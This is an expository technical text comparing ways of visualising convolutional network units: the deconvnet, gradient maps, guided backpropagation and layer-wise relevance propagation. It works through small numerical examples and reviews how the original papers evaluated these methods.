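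It is also unclear how much the deconvnet contributed to the diagnosis. The gap in the middle frequencies was visible in the first-layer filters, which anyone can display without a deconvnet. Only the aliasing was seen in projections, and the deconvnet may have caused some of it, because running a strided layer backwards can produce checkerboard patterns. The filter copies overlap somewhat more evenly in the new model than in AlexNet, so the new model's projections could look cleaner even if its units were no better.

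### The occlusion test

Zeiler and Fergus checked the projections by moving a grey square across an image and running the classifier again at each position. They recorded the probability of the correct class, the most probable class, and the activity of one layer 5 feature map, summed over every location in the map. They chose the map that responded most strongly to the uncovered image and compared the results with its projection.

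In the first of three photographs, which shows a Pomeranian, the strongest feature map responds to the dog's face. Covering the face with a square reduces both the map's activity and the probability of "Pomeranian". If the square covers the face but not a ball in the picture, the most probable class becomes "tennis ball".

The second photograph is labelled "car wheel". The strongest layer 5 map responds to text on the car, and its projection shows the text, but the probability of "car wheel" depends most on the wheel. In the third photograph, of an Afghan hound, the strongest map responds to the faces in the scene, but the classifier is more sensitive to the dog.

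This is possible because the class score combines many feature maps, and a strong activation can have a small effect on it. Suppose that a text map has an activation of 10 and contributes to the "car wheel" score with a weight of 0.1, while a wheel map has an activation of 4 and a weight of 2. The score is 1 + 8 = 9. Covering the text removes the larger activation but lowers the score only to 8, whereas covering the wheel lowers it to 1. (The real network has further layers in between, so the effect of a map is not a fixed weight.)

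The deconvnet worked correctly in the car wheel example, since the projection started from the text map and showed text. But the result conflicts with Zeiler and Fergus's broader claim that, because the network learned to classify, the projections implicitly show which parts of an image are discriminative. In two of their three examples, the strongest map's projection shows something other than what the classifier relies on most for the correct class.

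In all three, the map's activity fell sharply when the square covered the region shown in the projection. Zeiler and Fergus concluded that the projection corresponds to the structure that stimulates the map, and that the result validates their other projections.

The occlusion test does support the location of the projections. The layer sizes in Zeiler and Fergus's model imply that a layer 5 unit has a receptive field of 139 × 139 pixels in a 224 × 224 image, so a projection that correctly picks out a face or a line of text within that area is informative. The evidence covers only three photographs and the strongest map in each, and Zeiler and Fergus judged the match by eye. A grey square can also disturb the network itself by adding edges that were not in the photograph.

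The occlusion test does not show that the picture's details are specific to the unit. A cruder method that found the region exciting a unit and copied every edge in it would also pass. For the car wheel photograph, this method would draw the text, and covering the text would reduce the map's activity just as before. But it would draw the same picture for any other unit excited by that region, including one that responded only to the colour of the paint behind the letters.

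Testing for this requires comparing projections from different units on the same image, preferably units excited by the same region. If the pictures hardly change, most of their detail comes from the image and its switches. Zeiler and Fergus did not make this comparison, but other researchers later did.

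## How the deconvnet differs from the gradient (December 2013)

A month after the first version of *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* appeared, Simonyan and colleagues compared the deconvnet with backpropagation layer by layer. They found that the two treat convolution and max pooling the same way and differ only at the ReLU.

### The comparison layer by layer

Let X_n be a layer's input in the forward pass and X_(n+1) its output. In the backward pass, G_n is the gradient of the chosen unit f with respect to X_n, and R_n is the deconvnet's signal at the same place. K̂ is the flipped filter, and 1(…) is 1 where the condition in brackets holds and 0 elsewhere.

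| Layer | Forward pass | Gradient | Deconvnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution | X_(n+1) = X_n * K | G_n = G_(n+1) * K̂ | R_n = R_(n+1) * K̂ |
| ReLU | X_(n+1) = max(0, X_n) | G_n = G_(n+1) · 1(X_n > 0) | R_n = R_(n+1) · 1(R_(n+1) > 0) |
| Max pooling | Keep the largest value in each window | Send G_(n+1) to the position of the maximum | Send R_(n+1) to the position of the maximum |

A convolution is linear, so its derivative consists of the filter weights and is the same for every image. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016), in *Salient deconvolutional networks*, point out that reversing a convolution therefore requires no information from the forward pass. The same is true of fully connected layers, where the deconvnet and backpropagation both multiply by the transposed weight matrix. Reversing max pooling does require such information, which the deconvnet gets from its switches.

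The gradient and the deconvnet start from the same unit and apply the same rules at convolution and pooling layers. Their signals therefore stay equal, apart from the scale of the starting value, until they reach a ReLU where the two rules give different results. Below that ReLU the signals can differ everywhere, even in layers where both procedures apply the same rule.

### The two ReLU rules

For one unit with forward input z and a signal s arriving from above, the rules are:

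- gradient: pass s on if z > 0, otherwise pass on 0;
- deconvnet: pass s on if s > 0, otherwise pass on 0.

There are four combinations of signs:

| Forward input z | Signal s | Gradient passes on | Deconvnet passes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Positive | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| Negative | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Negative | −2 | 0 | 0 |

The rules disagree when an active unit receives a negative signal and when an inactive unit receives a positive one. In *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Grün, Rupprecht and colleagues (2016) explain that backpropagation blocks signals based on information from the lower layers and the image, while the deconvnet blocks them based on the signal from the layers above.

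Simonyan and colleagues describe the deconvnet's rule as "slightly different" from the gradient's. The formulas look almost the same, but the deconvnet's rule produces numbers that are no longer derivatives of the unit.

### Contrast normalisation and overlapping pooling windows

The equivalence outside the ReLU has two exceptions, which depend on the network and on the implementation.

One is contrast normalisation, which the deconvnet skips and which Simonyan and colleagues left out of their comparison. Suppose that two feature maps both have the value 1 at some position, a₁ = a₂ = 1, and that the layer outputs

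b₁ = a₁ / (1 + a₁² + a₂²) = 1/3

If a signal of 1 arrives at b₁, the gradient passes 1/9 to a₁ and −2/9 to a₂, because raising a₂ would lower b₁. The deconvnet passes 1 to a₁ and nothing to a₂.

This formula exaggerates the effect to keep the numbers simple. Mahendran and Vedaldi tried both treatments on AlexNet and found only a minor difference in the pictures. VGG-16 has no such layer, so the exception doesn't apply to it.

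Overlapping pooling windows are the other exception. For example, if windows of three move two positions at a time over the values 1, 4, 9, 3 and 2, the windows are (1, 4, 9) and (9, 3, 2), and the 9 is the maximum of both. If signals of 5 and −2 return from the two windows, the gradient at that position is 5 − 2 = 3, because changing the 9 would change both outputs. Mahendran and Vedaldi's formula for reversing a pooling layer includes this sum.

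A program that unpools by writing values into an empty grid may not add values that land on the same position. The documentation of PyTorch, a neural network library, warns that its unpooling layer can give different results from run to run when a position occurs more than once. A reply in the forum thread *Output of nn.MaxUnpool2d is not unique* explains that overlapping windows can send two values to the same position. If the program kept only one of them, the position in this example would hold 5 or −2 instead of their sum, 3, and the backward ReLU would then give 5 or 0. Two programs described as deconvnets can therefore produce different projections for AlexNet, whose pooling windows overlap.

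### An example with three hidden units

This small network has no pooling or normalisation, so any difference between the two maps comes from the ReLU. The image has two pixels, x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2. The inputs to the three hidden units are

z₁ = x₁ + x₂ = 3

z₂ = x₁ − x₂ = −1

z₃ = −x₁ + x₂ = 1

After the ReLUs, the hidden units have the values h₁ = 3, h₂ = 0 and h₃ = 1. The unit to visualise is

u = 2h₁ + h₂ − 3h₃ = 6 + 0 − 3 = 3

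Both procedures start with a signal of 1 at u and multiply it by the weights 2, 1 and −3.

| Hidden unit | Forward input z | Signal arriving | Gradient passes on | Deconvnet passes on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | −3 | −3 | 0 |

The last step multiplies these numbers by each hidden unit's weights and adds the results:

- gradient: 2 · (1, 1) + 0 · (1, −1) − 3 · (−1, 1) = (5, −1)
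- deconvnet: 2 · (1, 1) + 1 · (1, −1) + 0 · (−1, 1) = (3, 1)

Zeiler and Fergus's deconvnet starts from the activation, here 3, so the result is (9, 3), which looks the same after rescaling.

The maps give the second pixel opposite signs. Increasing x₂ from 2 to 2.1 changes the hidden units to 3.1, 0 and 1.1, so u falls by 0.1 to 6.2 − 3.3 = 2.9, as the gradient predicts. Reading the deconvnet's value of 1 as a derivative would instead predict a rise to 3.1.

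The deconvnet's numbers are nevertheless a correct derivative for certain other images. As long as x₁ + x₂ is positive, the network computes

u = 5x₁ − x₂ if x₂ > x₁

u = 3x₁ + x₂ if x₁ > x₂

The image (1, 2) belongs to the upper case, but the deconvnet gives the slopes of the lower case. For the image (2, 1), hidden units 1 and 2 are active, u is 7, and both procedures give (3, 1). The two maps always agree if no active unit receives a negative signal and no inactive unit receives a positive one.

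### Inactive units and inhibition

The deconvnet passes a signal of 1 through hidden unit 2, which is inactive for this image. This adds 1 to the first pixel's value and subtracts 1 from the second's, although a small change to either pixel does not affect u through this unit.

Max pooling makes the deconvnet less likely to send a positive signal to an inactive unit. Unpooling sends a signal only to the position of the maximum in each window. If pooling follows the ReLU, the unit at that position is inactive only when every unit in the window is. All the outputs are then zero, so the switch records whichever position the software picks in a tie, and the deconvnet can still send a positive signal there.

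The deconvnet blocks the signal of −3 at hidden unit 3, which is active and inhibits u. This removes the second pixel's negative effect on u from the result, but also part of the first pixel's positive effect. Raising x₁ lowers h₃, which raises u, and this accounts for 3 of the 5 in the gradient. The deconvnet therefore loses positive effects as well as negative ones whenever a pixel raises a unit's activation by suppressing something that inhibits it.

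*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) discusses a small network in which this removes the whole map. The output depends on the inputs only through one hidden unit with a negative effect on it. For example, let

h = max(0, 1 − i₁ − i₂) and y = 1 − h

With i₁ = 0.2 and i₂ = 0.3, both h and y are 0.5. Raising either input by 0.1 raises y by 0.1, so the gradient is (1, 1). The deconvnet blocks the signal of −1 that arrives at h, so its map is (0, 0).

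The gradient fails on the same network for different inputs. If i₁ + i₂ is more than 1, h is inactive and the gradient is also (0, 0), even though the inputs together make y 1 rather than 0.

### Why deconvnet maps do not add up

Mahendran and Vedaldi note that backpropagation is linear in the backward signal, even though the network itself is not linear in the image. If f and g are two units or class scores, the gradient map of f + g is therefore the sum of their separate gradient maps. The deconvnet doesn't have this property, because rectifying a sum is different from adding rectified values. With signals of 2 and −3,

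max(0, 2 − 3) = 0, but max(0, 2) + max(0, −3) = 2

To see the effect on a map, add a second output to the three-unit network, with the weights −2, −1 and 3:

v = −2h₁ − h₂ + 3h₃ = −3

This output always equals −u. It could not be an active rectified unit on this image, but it could be a class score, which can be negative.

| Map | Gradient | Deconvnet |
|---|---|---|
| u | (5, −1) | (3, 1) |
| v | (−5, 1) | (−3, 3) |
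| Sum of the two maps | (0, 0) | (0, 4) |

The sum u + v is zero for every image, so no pixel affects it. The gradient maps for u and v therefore add up to zero, but the deconvnet maps add up to 4 at the second pixel. Flipping the sign of all the output weights flips the sign of the gradient, but in the deconvnet it changes which hidden units contribute.

This matters when comparing two classes, with scores u and v, to find which pixels favour u over v. One way is to map the difference u − v, whose weights are 4, 2 and −6. The deconvnet then gives (6, 2). Another way is to subtract the map of v from the map of u, which gives (6, −2). The second pixel seems to favour u in the first calculation and v in the second. With gradients, both calculations give (10, −2).

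Because of the backward ReLU, adding up Zeiler and Fergus's single-activation projections for a hidden layer would not, in general, give the projection of the whole layer. In the unsupervised model of 2011, which had no ReLU in its downward path, the two would have been exactly equal. The backward ReLU therefore removed a property that had made single-activation pictures easy to interpret as parts of a complete reconstruction.

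### How the image affects the map

In the three-unit network, the deconvnet's map has the same direction for every image. When the deconvnet starts from the activation, it gives (9, 3) for the image (1, 2) and (21, 7) for the image (2, 1), both multiples of (3, 1). The gradient is (5, −1) for the first image and (3, 1) for the second, because the forward mask changes.

In any network of convolutions, fully connected layers and ReLUs without pooling, the deconvnet takes only the starting activation from the image. The weights determine all the backward signals and hence which of them the backward ReLU blocks. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, derive a formula for the map of a network with one convolutional and one fully connected layer. For the deconvnet, the formula depends on the image only through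 a normalising factor that sets the map's overall strength.

The biases don't affect the direction of the deconvnet's map either. Subtracting 2 from the input of hidden unit 3 would make that unit inactive on the image (1, 2) and change the gradient from (5, −1) to (2, 2). The deconvnet's map would still point in the direction (3, 1).

With max pooling, the switches vary from image to image. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015) notes that, apart from the classifier's output, the deconvnet seems to use image information from the forward pass only in unpooling.

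Zeiler and Fergus's classifier has pooling after layers 1, 2 and 5. A projection from a layer 5 feature map starts before that layer's pooling, so it goes down through layers 5, 4 and 3 without using any switches. When it reaches the output of layer 2, it has the same pattern for every image, apart from its strength, its position and any cropping at the border. The differences in shape between the nine projections in a layer 5 grid therefore come from the switches in layers 2 and 1. A gradient would also use the forward masks of layers 4 and 3, so it could already differ between the nine photographs before it reached layer 2.

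### Does the gradient generalise the deconvnet?

Simonyan and colleagues concluded that gradient-based visualisation "can be seen as the generalisation" of the deconvnet, because gradients work for units in any layer, while Zeiler and Fergus had visualised only convolutional layers. Simonyan's group visualised class scores, which come from a fully connected layer.

The claim is too strong if "generalisation" has its usual mathematical meaning, in which the general method includes the other as a special case. No choice of unit or layer makes backpropagation apply the deconvnet's ReLU rule. In the three-unit network, the gradient of u for the image (1, 2) is (5, −1), which is not a multiple of (3, 1).

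The reason they gave does not distinguish the methods either, because a deconvnet can start from a fully connected layer by using the transpose of its weight matrix. Mahendran and Vedaldi later did this with AlexNet's class scores. Zeiler and Fergus chose to use only convolutional layers in their experiments.

Mahendran and Vedaldi reverse the relationship by extending the deconvnet to a family of backward passes, in which each layer can have its own reversal rule. They show that backpropagation and the original deconvnet are both special cases of this family. This is more accurate, since neither method includes the other. It also preserves the important difference that, of the named methods they compare, only backpropagation has an immediate interpretation as the derivative of the network.

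The gradient is still the more general method in one sense, because the chain rule determines how to reverse any differentiable layer, including contrast normalisation, average pooling and smooth activation functions. The deconvnet was designed for ReLU networks, so someone must decide how to reverse other kinds of layer. The documentation for Facebook's visualisation library TorchRay warns that networks with other non-linearities may require further modifications.

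A 2021 review, *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks in Image Classification*, still repeats the original wording that gradient backpropagation is a generalisation of the deconvnet because the two are equivalent except for the rectification step. This conclusion doesn't follow, because the two methods differ at that step.

### The deconvnet in software

The layer-by-layer comparison makes the deconvnet easy to program. Libraries for neural networks already compute gradients, so a programmer only has to replace the function that handles the ReLU in the backward pass. In PyTorch, with `grad_output` for the signal arriving from above, the two versions are:

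```
gradient:    grad_output * (input > 0)
deconvnet:   grad_output.clamp(min=0)
```

The `clamp` function replaces negative values with zero. TorchRay uses this line for the deconvnet, and its documentation describes the modified backward ReLU as the only change.

Captum, a library of explanation methods for PyTorch, does the same. According to Captum's *Deconvolution* page, the method computes the gradient of the chosen output with respect to the input but overrides the gradients of the ReLU functions, without regard to the sign of the ReLU's input. The source code of Captum does this in four steps:

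1. Search the network for ReLU modules.
2. Attach a small function, called a hook, to each one. During the backward pass, the hook replaces the usual result with the rectified signal from above.
3. Run the ordinary gradient computation.
4. Remove the hooks, so that later gradients are correct again.

The same code also implements guided backpropagation, which applies both the forward mask and the backward ReLU. A true-or-false setting selects the method. For the deconvnet, the hook rectifies the signal before the forward mask has acted on it, and for guided backpropagation it does so afterwards. Captum's separate `NeuronDeconvolution` class starts from a hidden unit instead of a network output, as Zeiler and Fergus did.

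Because every other layer uses its ordinary derivative, this version adds the signals from overlapping pooling windows. It also sends the signal through contrast normalisation, which the original deconvnet skipped. Captum starts from a derivative of 1 rather than from the unit's activation, which changes only the overall strength of the map.

According to Captum's documentation, the override works only if the network defines its ReLUs as modules (`nn.ReLU`). PyTorch also lets programmers call the ReLU as a plain function, and the search for modules cannot find those calls. These ReLUs keep their ordinary gradient, so if a network uses only function calls, the resulting "deconvolution" is the gradient map. The three-unit network provides a quick test. For the image (1, 2), a working deconvnet returns (3, 1), and a result of (5, −1) means the override had no effect.

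## Networks without pooling and guided backpropagation (2014)

At the end of 2014, Jost Tobias Springenberg, Alexey Dosovitskiy, Thomas Brox and Martin Riedmiller of the University of Freiburg tried the deconvnet on a classifier without max pooling. Such a network has no switches, which are the deconvnet's main source of information about the image. The deconvnet gave usable pictures only for the lowest layers. In *Striving for Simplicity*, they therefore proposed guided backpropagation, a modified rule that works without switches.

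### Replacing max pooling with strided convolutions

The main aim of the work was to find out which parts of a convolutional network are necessary. Max pooling shrinks the feature maps, but so does a convolution with a stride of 2, and Springenberg and colleagues tested whether the shrinking is all that matters. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 × 32 photographs in ten classes. These are the errors for four versions of their largest base network:

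| Version | Test error |
|---|---|
| Max pooling | 9.74% |
| No pooling, larger stride in the preceding convolution | 10.19% |
| A new convolution with stride 2 in place of each pooling layer | 9.08% |
| Max pooling, plus an extra convolution before each pooling layer | 9.31% |

The new strided convolutions did better than ordinary max pooling. Most of the gain probably comes from having more layers, since the version with both extra convolutions and pooling did almost as well.

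They then trained a larger network of this kind, with 12 convolutional layers, on ImageNet. The receptive fields in the last column follow from the layer sizes.

| Layers | Filter sizes | Strides | Receptive field of the last layer in the row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 11 × 11, 1 × 1, 3 × 3 | 4, 1, 2 | 19 × 19 pixels |
| 4 to 6 | 5 × 5, 1 × 1, 3 × 3 | 1, 1, 2 | 67 × 67 |
| 7 to 9 | 3 × 3, 1 × 1, 3 × 3 | 1, 1, 2 | 131 × 131 |
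| 10 to 12 | 3 × 3, 1 × 1, 1 × 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 195 × 195 |

Layer 12 has 1,000 feature maps, one for each class. The network averages the 6 × 6 values in each map to get the class score, so it has no fully connected layers. It has about a sixth as many weights as AlexNet but a similar top-1 error (41.2% versus 40.7%). A poor classifier is therefore unlikely to explain a failure of the deconvnet on this network.

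### The deconvnet without switches

Suppose two neighbouring units have the outputs (3, 0) on one image and (0, 3) on another, and a signal of 1 returns from the layer above. With max pooling, the switch sends it back as (1, 0) for the first image and (0, 1) for the second, whereas a strided convolution with weights p and q sends back (p, q) for both images.

With no switches in any layer, the deconvnet produces one fixed pattern for each feature map. The image affects only the pattern's strength and, if the projection starts from the most active unit in the map, its position. For a class score, the position is also fixed, because reversing the average sends an equal share of the signal to all 36 positions.

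Springenberg and colleagues saw the absence of switches partly as an advantage. They pointed out that switches tie a projection to one image, so the usual deconvnet does not show learned features directly. Without switches, a deconvnet can visualise a filter from the weights alone.

This worked for the first three layers. In layer 2, where the filters are 1 × 1, the picture is a weighted sum of the first-layer filters that have positive weights. The layer 3 pictures contained Gabor filters, which are patches of parallel stripes that fade towards the edges. Most image classifiers learn such filters in their first layer, but in this network they appeared only in the third.

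The deconvnet failed to produce sharp, recognisable structure for higher layers. *Striving for Simplicity* attributes this to invariance. Units in lower layers respond to a narrow range of patterns, so one image can represent them, but units in higher layers respond to many different patterns that no single image can represent. Reconstructing a pattern for a higher-layer unit therefore requires information from a particular input image to determine which pattern to show.

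A unit that responds to an edge of either direction shows the problem in its simplest form:

u = max(0, x₁ − x₂) + max(0, x₂ − x₁)

For the images (2, 1) and (1, 2), u is 1. The deconvnet sends a signal of 1 through both hidden units, whichever of them is active, and gets

(1, −1) + (−1, 1) = (0, 0)

The map is blank although the unit responds to both edges. The gradient uses the forward mask, which selects the active hidden unit, so it is (1, −1) for the first image and (−1, 1) for the second. In real units the patterns rarely cancel so completely, but summing them over many poses of an object would blur them similarly.

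The explanation is plausible, but Springenberg and colleagues did not measure how invariant the units were or check whether the more invariant ones had worse pictures. Invariance also doesn't rule out a recognisable picture. Simonyan and colleagues used activation maximisation to produce one synthetic image per class, and got understandable images that combine several aspects of a class's appearance. However, their search runs the network forwards at every step, so it uses new forward masks as the image develops, whereas the deconvnet never uses a forward mask.

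Checkerboard patterns may also have made the pictures less clear. The network has four strided layers whose filter widths are not multiples of their strides. *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts* warns that stacked transposed convolutions often compound such patterns, creating them at several scales. The network also has no unpooling to break up the signal with zeros. But the patterns can't be the main cause of the failure, because guided backpropagation runs through the same strided layers and gives sharp pictures.

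### The guided rule

Guided backpropagation combines the conditions of the gradient and the deconvnet. For a unit with forward input z and a signal s arriving from above, the rule is:

- pass s on if z > 0 and s > 0, otherwise pass on 0.

Nie and colleagues write all the rules as h(s) · g′(z), where g′ is the slope of g. For the gradient, h leaves the signal unchanged and g is the ReLU. For the deconvnet, h is the ReLU and g leaves its input unchanged, so its slope is always 1. Guided backpropagation uses the ReLU for both.

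Guided backpropagation is named for the signal from the higher layers, which adds guidance to ordinary backpropagation. Springenberg and colleagues wanted to stop negative gradients, which belong to units that reduce the activation of the unit they were visualising.

In the three-unit network from the comparison with the gradient, with the image (1, 2), the signals 2, 1 and −3 arrive at the hidden units:

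| Hidden unit | Forward input z | Signal arriving | Gradient passes on | Deconvnet passes on | Guided backpropagation passes on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | −3 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| **Map** | | | (5, −1) | (3, 1) | (2, 2) |

Only hidden unit 1 is active and receives a positive signal, so the guided map is 2 · (1, 1) = (2, 2). This map depends on the image, unlike the deconvnet's. For the image (2, 1), hidden units 1 and 2 both meet the conditions, and the guided map is (3, 1).

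*Striving for Simplicity* says in a caption that the deconvnet and guided backpropagation do not compute a true gradient "but rather an imputed version". In statistics, imputing means filling in a missing value with a substitute. Here the substitute is too small for the first pixel (2 instead of 5) and has the wrong sign for the second (2 instead of −1).

The deconvnet's map, (3, 1), is the correct gradient of u for some other images, but the guided map, (2, 2), is not the gradient at any image where u has a derivative. Adding the forward mask to the deconvnet therefore does not necessarily bring the result closer to a gradient. Guided backpropagation gives the true gradient only if the negative signals it blocks at active units would not change the resulting pixel values, which is always true when there are no such signals.

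Like the deconvnet, it also gives zero to a pixel that raises the chosen unit only by suppressing something that inhibits it.

### Forward masks in place of switches

Springenberg and colleagues suggest that the pattern of active ReLUs in a sense substitutes for the switches. Both record where in a feature map the image produced a response, and both restrict the backward signal to certain positions.

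In a pooling window with the values 0.2, 0.9, 0 and 0.4, a switch sends the signal only to the 0.9. A forward mask is less selective here, since it lets the signal through at the three positions with positive values. But a network has a forward mask at every ReLU, including those in layers without pooling. A mask can also record that a feature is absent from a whole region, whereas a switch always points to some position, even if every value in the window is zero.

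For the unit that responds to either edge, the forward mask works as Springenberg and colleagues propose. Guided backpropagation gives (1, −1) for the image (2, 1) and (−1, 1) for (1, 2), whereas the deconvnet's map was blank for both. The improvement comes entirely from the forward mask, because both backward signals are positive and the backward ReLU leaves them unchanged.

The same reasoning applies to the full network. Without pooling, guided backpropagation and the deconvnet differ only in the forward mask, so if one works and the other fails on the same unit, the mask must be the cause. Guided backpropagation differs from the gradient only in the backward ReLU.

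### The comparisons

Springenberg and colleagues showed deconvnet and guided backpropagation images for selected filters in layers 6 and 9. The guided images used the ten ImageNet patches that most strongly activated each filter, much like Zeiler and Fergus's grids of nine, and appear beside the corresponding crops from the photographs.

They also compared the gradient, the deconvnet and guided backpropagation at the top of the network, starting from the largest activation in layer 12 and from the highest class score. To find out what switches add, they replaced the trained network's strides with 2 × 2 max pooling.

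This can considerably change the values that reach the next layer. A convolution with a stride of 2 computes only one of the four responses in each 2 × 2 block, in effect the top-left one. If the four values are 0.2, 0.9, 0 and 0.4, the original network passes on 0.2 and the altered one passes on 0.9. For the same feature maps, the next layer therefore gets inputs at least as large as in the original network, though its weights are suited to the original values. Springenberg and colleagues do not report a classification error for the altered network or explain how they treated the first layer, whose stride is 4.

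The deconvnet might have done poorly for this reason, so they added a control with CaffeNet, a network similar to AlexNet that comes with the Caffe software library. CaffeNet had max pooling throughout its training. The projections started from its last layer, which produces the class scores.

| Network and starting point | Switches | Deconvnet | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-convolutional, layer 12 and class scores | None | Fails completely | Works well |
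| The same, with pooling added after training | Yes | Worse than guided backpropagation | Works equally well |
| CaffeNet, class scores | Yes | Less clean than guided backpropagation | Cleaner |

The first two rows are good evidence that the deconvnet depends on switches. They agree with Zeiler and Fergus's earlier experiment, in which choosing the pooling positions uniformly at random destroyed almost all the structure in a projection. Nie and colleagues later found the same dependence in a small network with random weights. The deconvnet produced noise until they added max pooling, while guided backpropagation produced a recognisable picture with or without it.

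The CaffeNet control shows that adding pooling after training can't fully explain why the deconvnet's pictures looked worse, but it does not show that the deconvnet fails on ordinary networks. Zeiler and Fergus had used it only up to layer 5, and CaffeNet's class scores are three fully connected layers further up. The signal has to pass through those layers without switches, so this is a harder case than the one they designed the method for.

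### How strong the evidence is

Springenberg and colleagues judged guided backpropagation better by looking at a few pictures. They show reconstructions for four photographs in the layer 12 comparison and four in the CaffeNet control, and do not explain how they chose the photographs. They describe the new reconstructions as "significantly more accurate" but give no numerical score for accuracy or sharpness.

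Grün and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2016 with VGG-16, which does have max pooling. They also judged by eye, using photographs of an indigo bunting and a saxophone, and found guided backpropagation the sharpest of the backward methods. This makes it more likely that the difference in appearance is real and not specific to one network.

But a sharper picture may not describe the unit more accurately. The forward masks, like the switches, are the same whichever unit the backward pass starts from, so the sharp outlines may come from the image rather than the unit. In the four-photograph comparisons, each backward pass starts from the largest activation, which probably belongs to the main object anyway.

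*Striving for Simplicity* does not test whether the map depends on the chosen unit. Two years later, Mahendran and Vedaldi tested this and found that, for deep layers, the map hardly changed when they chose a different unit.

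## The first controlled comparisons with gradient maps (2015 to 2016)

Until 2015, researchers compared deconvnet projections and gradient maps mostly by eye. Two groups then ran more controlled experiments. Wojciech Samek and colleagues measured how well each method finds the parts of an image that a classifier relies on. Mahendran and Vedaldi changed the backward pass one component at a time, and also changed the unit it starts from.

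### Region perturbation

A heat map gives each pixel a number for its importance to a class score. If the numbers are right, destroying the most important parts of the image should lower the score quickly. In *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, Samek's group turned this idea into a test:

1. Compute a heat map for the class that the network predicts.
2. Divide the image into squares of 9 × 9 pixels and rank them by their values in the heat map.
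3. Replace every pixel in the top square with a random colour, run the classifier again and record the class score.
4. Do the same to the next square, keeping the earlier damage, and continue for 100 squares, which cover 15.7% of the image.

The result is the average fall in the class score, or "area over the perturbation curve" (AOPC):

AOPC = 1/(L + 1) · Σ_k [f(x₀) − f(x_k)], averaged over all images

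Here f is the class score, x₀ the original image, x_k the image after k replacements, and L the number of replacements. The sum runs from k = 0 to L.

Suppose a class score of 10 depends on three squares, which contribute 4, 3 and 1. Destroying them in that order gives scores of 10, 6, 3 and 2. The falls from the original score are 0, 4, 7 and 8, which average 4.75. In the opposite order, the scores are 10, 9, 6 and 2, and the average fall is 3.25. Both orders end with the same image, but the better ranking has a higher average because the score falls sooner.

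Samek and colleagues compared the gradient, the deconvnet and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which members of the same group had developed. LRP divides the class score among the units of each lower layer in turn, in proportion to their contributions (activation times weight), so in its exact form the pixel values add up to the score. In the three-unit network from the comparison with the gradient, LRP gives 5 and −2 for the image (1, 2), which add up to u = 3, whereas the deconvnet's values, 9 and 3, add up to 12.

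The experiment used two trained networks with AlexNet's architecture. One was the Caffe reference model, trained on ImageNet, and the other had learned to recognise 205 types of place from about 2.4 million photographs in the MIT Places collection. Samek's group tested the ImageNet model on 5,040 ImageNet photographs, and the place classifier on 5,040 photographs from MIT Places and 5,040 from SUN397, another collection of scenes. The baseline was a random ranking of the squares, and the group repeated the random replacements ten times.

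### The deconvnet in second place

In the AOPC curves that Samek's group presented, LRP scored highest on all three collections. The deconvnet came second and did significantly better than the random ranking. The gradient came last of the three methods, and on SUN397 it did worse than random.

They also compared how well the heat maps compress, on the grounds that a map full of noise and irrelevant detail makes a larger file. These are the average sizes as PNG files:

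| Test images | Gradient | Deconvnet | LRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| SUN397 | 183 KB | 166 KB | 154 KB |
| ImageNet | 177 KB | 164 KB | 154 KB |
| MIT Places | 183 KB | 167 KB | 155 KB |

The order is the same as for AOPC, but file size is weak evidence, since a blank map would compress best of all.

Samek and colleagues give three reasons why the deconvnet did worse than LRP. The backward ReLU discards negative evidence, such as a missing stroke that counts against reading a digit as a 9. The method doesn't normalise the signal at each layer, so a few large values can dominate the map. Finally, the deconvnet uses only the weights when it passes the signal back through a filter, so a lower unit that responded strongly to the image gets no larger share than one that barely responded.

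The gradient has a different problem, which is that it measures the effect of small changes, whereas the test replaces whole squares. In a photograph of a scooter on an empty street, the gradient can be large on the street because drawing something like a motorbike there would raise the score. The derivative is correct, but the street is not why the network recognised a scooter. The test therefore favours methods that highlight evidence already in the image.

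Samek's group also attribute the gradient's result to the forward mask, which switches abruptly between 0 and 1, so a small change in the image can produce a very different map. They describe the deconvnet as continuous because the function max(0, s) has no jumps. This is true of its ReLU rule but not of the whole backward pass, because both networks in the experiment had max pooling. If a pooling window contains 0.50 and 0.49, a tiny change to the image can reverse their order, and the switch sends the signal to another position.

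Their explanation for SUN397 is that its photographs differ from the place classifier's training photographs, so the gradient is computed on inputs for which training did not shape the classifier well. On the MIT Places photographs, the same network's gradient maps did beat the random ranking, at least for the first squares.

### Square size and random noise

The deconvnet's advantage over the gradient depends on the size of the squares. For the journal version in 2016, Samek and colleagues repeated the experiment with squares of 1, 3, 5 and 19 pixels a side. The deconvnet beat the gradient only with the 9- and 19-pixel squares. LRP was the best method at every size.

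They attribute this to the filter-like patterns in deconvnet maps. The first-layer filters are 11 pixels wide, so a square 9 or 19 pixels wide destroys most or all of the pattern that a filter responds to. Replacing a few single pixels hardly changes the filter's response, even if the map marks the right location. The ranking of the two methods therefore depends partly on the use of 9-pixel squares.

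A more general objection to region perturbation is that squares of random colours make the images unlike the training data, so the score may fall because the noise confuses the classifier and not only because the original content is gone. The random baseline partly controls for this because it adds the same amount of noise, but the noise can be arranged differently. One hundred adjacent squares can form a single 90 × 90 block, while 100 scattered squares create new edges all over the image.

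Samek and colleagues chose random colours because a more realistic replacement would need a model of what images look like, which could bias the results, and because they wanted to see how the classifier behaves on images unlike its training data. In the 2015 version, they compared four kinds of replacement on SUN397: uniformly random colours, random colours that follow the statistics of photographs, the average colour at each position, and blurring. For each kind, they replaced the most relevant squares first in one run and the least relevant first in another. The gap between the two runs was largest with the random colours. The network still performed well with blurred squares and average colours.

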